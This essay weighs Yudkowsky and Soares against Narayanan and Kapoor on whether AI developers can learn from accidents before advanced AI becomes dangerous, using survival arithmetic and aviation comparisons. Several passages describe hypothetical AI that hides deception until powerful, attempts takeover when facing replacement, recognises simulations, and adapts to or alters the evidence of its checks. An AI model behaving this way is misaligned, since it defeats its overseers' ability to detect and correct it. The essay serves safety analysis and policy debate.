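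Yudkowsky and Soares contrast AI with the moon program, whose engineers understood every component. That understanding allowed the engineers to trace the fire that killed the crew of Apollo 1 during a launch rehearsal in 1967. The probable causes were damaged wiring near a leaky cooling line, and pure oxygen and flammable materials in the cabin. Six of the seven later missions that attempted a moon landing succeeded. When an AI misbehaves, Yudkowsky and Soares write, the developer retrains it until the behavior is rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong.

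This is a fair description of much current practice. But developers can learn something about causes from ablation tests, in which they retrain a model without some of its data, even if nobody can read the model the way an engineer reads a wiring diagram.

Narayanan and Kapoor's best reply is that an AI would need control over money, machines or people, as well as great ability, to do enormous harm. Organizations can grant that control gradually and withdraw it when something goes wrong, so the outcome doesn't have to depend on a single moment. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an important engineering problem and think AI will help solve it, since defenders can use AI to look for deception and can also examine a model's internal workings.

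A sufficiently deceptive system would behave well until it had enough power to stop, so its good record would be poor evidence that it is safe. Yudkowsky compares relying on such a record to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether they can be trusted with a billion. Gradual progress does not remove the difference between an AI that expects a takeover to fail and one that expects it to succeed.

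An AI might still try to take over before it is likely to succeed. A commenter on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* suggests that a system with only a 10% chance of success might try if it expected more powerful systems to replace it. Developers could learn from the failed attempt, but they would not have seen how a system behaves when its chance is 95%.

The dispute is therefore largely about how much of what people learn in safe conditions carries over to dangerous ones. A Lawfare review of the book lists what happens before the first superhuman AI as one of three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares do not settle. They are right that if an AI ever becomes able to defeat everyone who might correct it, there will be a first attempt to control such a system, but that attempt won't necessarily fail.

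Developers could collect better evidence on this by writing down, before they train a new model, which faults they expect and which of their existing fixes should still work, then comparing those predictions with what happens. A long run of accurate predictions would make Carlsmith's reply more convincing, although all of that evidence would come from models too weak to take over.

### Surviving thirty failures

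Suppose that developers have to learn from 30 failures before advanced AI is safe, and that each failure has the same chance q of being unrecoverable. The chance of surviving all 30 is

(1 − q)³⁰

The chance is about 74% if q is 1% and about 4% if q is 10%. No airliner crash could have destroyed society, so q was practically zero for aviation, and it could learn from many hundreds of crashes.

The figure of 30 is only an illustration. Nobody knows q, and experience would not reveal it quickly. By the rule of three, if 30 failures all proved recoverable, q could still be as high as about 10%. Developers could have such a record because they had been very lucky or because they had never been in much danger.

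The calculation also assumes that the failures are independent, that q never changes, and that people learn only from failures that could have been final. Changing these assumptions greatly changes the result.

| Assumptions | Chance of survival |
|---|---|
| 30 failures, q = 1% | 74% |
| 30 failures, q = 10% | 4% |
| Precursors or simulations teach 25 of the 30 lessons safely; q = 10% for the other five | 59% |
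| Steps half as large: 60 failures, q = 5% | 5% |
| Steps half as large: 60 failures, q = 2.5% | 22% |
| 30 failures; q starts at 10% and falls by a tenth after each | 37% |
| 30 failures; q starts at 0.1% and rises by a fifth after each | 29% |

Precursors to accidents help most when they carry no risk of disaster themselves and someone recognizes them. AI developers have many precursors to learn from, but an agent that hides its behavior can keep them out of the record.

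Simulation can replace a dangerous failure with a safe one, as when Uber reran the Tempe crash with new software. But people learn from it only about situations that somebody thought to simulate. Unlike the Comet airliner tested in a water tank, an AI may also recognize a simulation and behave differently in it.

Halving the size of each step hardly changes the chance of survival if it halves q but doubles the number of failures. The chance improves only if q falls by more than half, perhaps because smaller steps give people time to notice trouble and stop.

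According to Idaho National Laboratory, engineers tested a small reactor, SNAP-10A, before its launch into space in 1965. They ran experiments at low power and increased it gradually, checking the reactor's behavior, shielding and stability. They could use physics to relate those measurements to operation at higher power. AI developers have no comparable theory for predicting when a more capable model will start to behave differently.

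The last two rows of the table show why it matters whether q rises or falls. If each lesson cuts the risk of the next failure by a tenth, the chance of survival stays above about 36% however many failures follow. Slower progress may not be enough. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post points out that if the risk on the nth attempt falls only as fast as 1/n, the risks add up without limit and a disaster eventually becomes certain, provided that people never stop trying and the attempts are independent.

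If models become dangerous faster than developers learn, q rises. In the last row's example, developers have a 93% chance of surviving the first 15 failures, so the method would probably seem to be working. Their chance of surviving the next 15 is only about 31%.

### Conditions that institutions could supply

Governments and companies could create systems for sharing reports, give a regulator the power to impose fixes, and preserve much of the evidence. Other industries have done all three. Narayanan and Kapoor support incident reporting, whistleblower protection and early warning systems because these would help whether AI turned out to be an ordinary technology or a far more dangerous one. In a later essay, they complain that the US government had taken no concrete action even on measures that people on both sides of that question support, such as transparency and audits. Leading companies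 have since promised to hire outside auditors, but these commitments are voluntary.

Incentives are harder to create. Aviation companies generally avoid competing on safety because a crash makes people nervous about every airline. Gupta (2020), in *Research summary*, describes an Airbus advertisement that implied its aircraft were safer than Boeing's. Many airlines objected to the advertisement, and Airbus withdrew it.

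Narayanan and Kapoor see a similar pressure toward safety in driverless cars, where companies with poor safety records did worse. They contrast this with social media, where it is hard to prove that a product caused a particular harm and neither the market nor regulators did enough. General-purpose AI will probably resemble cars in some uses and social media in others. Markets are least suited to preventing an existential disaster. Bostrom notes that reducing such a risk benefits everyone, including people who contribute nothing, so companies are likely to do too little.

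### Conditions that slower development could supply

A design becomes stable and accumulates enough exposure only if people go long enough without changing it. Slower development would also give investigators time to find the cause of an accident before the next model was released.

One way to slow development would be to limit AI capabilities and raise the limit only after developers had shown that their safeguards were adequate. This would require measuring capability, and Narayanan and Kapoor warn that standard tests are a poor guide to what AI can do in practice. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of people taking the bar exam, but that shows little about whether it could practice law.

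Even with a good measure, a limit would help people learn from accidents only if companies stayed below it for a while. A company that already considered its safeguards adequate might pause only briefly, if at all. It could also keep changing its models below the limit, so experience with one would still be a poor guide to the next. A minimum period of limited use before each increase would address this more directly.

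Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that restrictions can gain more than a few months, because competitors soon catch up and the basic techniques are widely known. But a few months could be enough for the kind of full investigation METR wants.

Companies can also slow the spread of AI into dangerous work without slowing research. According to Gupta, aviation companies have started by using AI for maintenance predictions, route planning and advice to staff, and have not given it full control of flights. They gain experience where mistakes do little harm. This approach offers less protection from a system that causes damage during testing, as OpenAI's agents did.

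### Conditions that may fail because of what advanced AI is

Unlike a cracked aircraft window frame, an AI that understands how people check it can adapt to the checks, and may be able to alter the evidence. Better institutions can make this harder by protecting logs and using tests that were not part of the AI's training. If researchers learn to read a model's internal workings reliably, they may detect a plan before the model acts on it. Even with these measures, a capable AI could still adapt to how it is checked.

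The two sides disagree most about whether the damage from an AI accident would be bounded. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can limit damage by strengthening whatever an attacker or a faulty AI might target. For example, better screening of orders for synthetic DNA would make biological attacks harder whether or not the attackers used AI. They also warn against relying on a few models, because one flaw could affect everything built on them, just as computer worms exploited the dominance of Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. These measures should work well against weaker systems and human criminals.

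Yudkowsky and Soares do not think any such defense would hold against a superintelligence, and they want governments to stop companies from building one. If they are right about what such a system could do, better investigations would not solve the problem, because an investigation comes after the failure.

The two positions lead to conflicting policies. Narayanan and Kapoor favor making powerful models widely available, including by publishing their weights, so that defenders everywhere can use them. They acknowledge that this could make a superintelligence harder to control, and advise governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course. But a government could not recall weights already downloaded.
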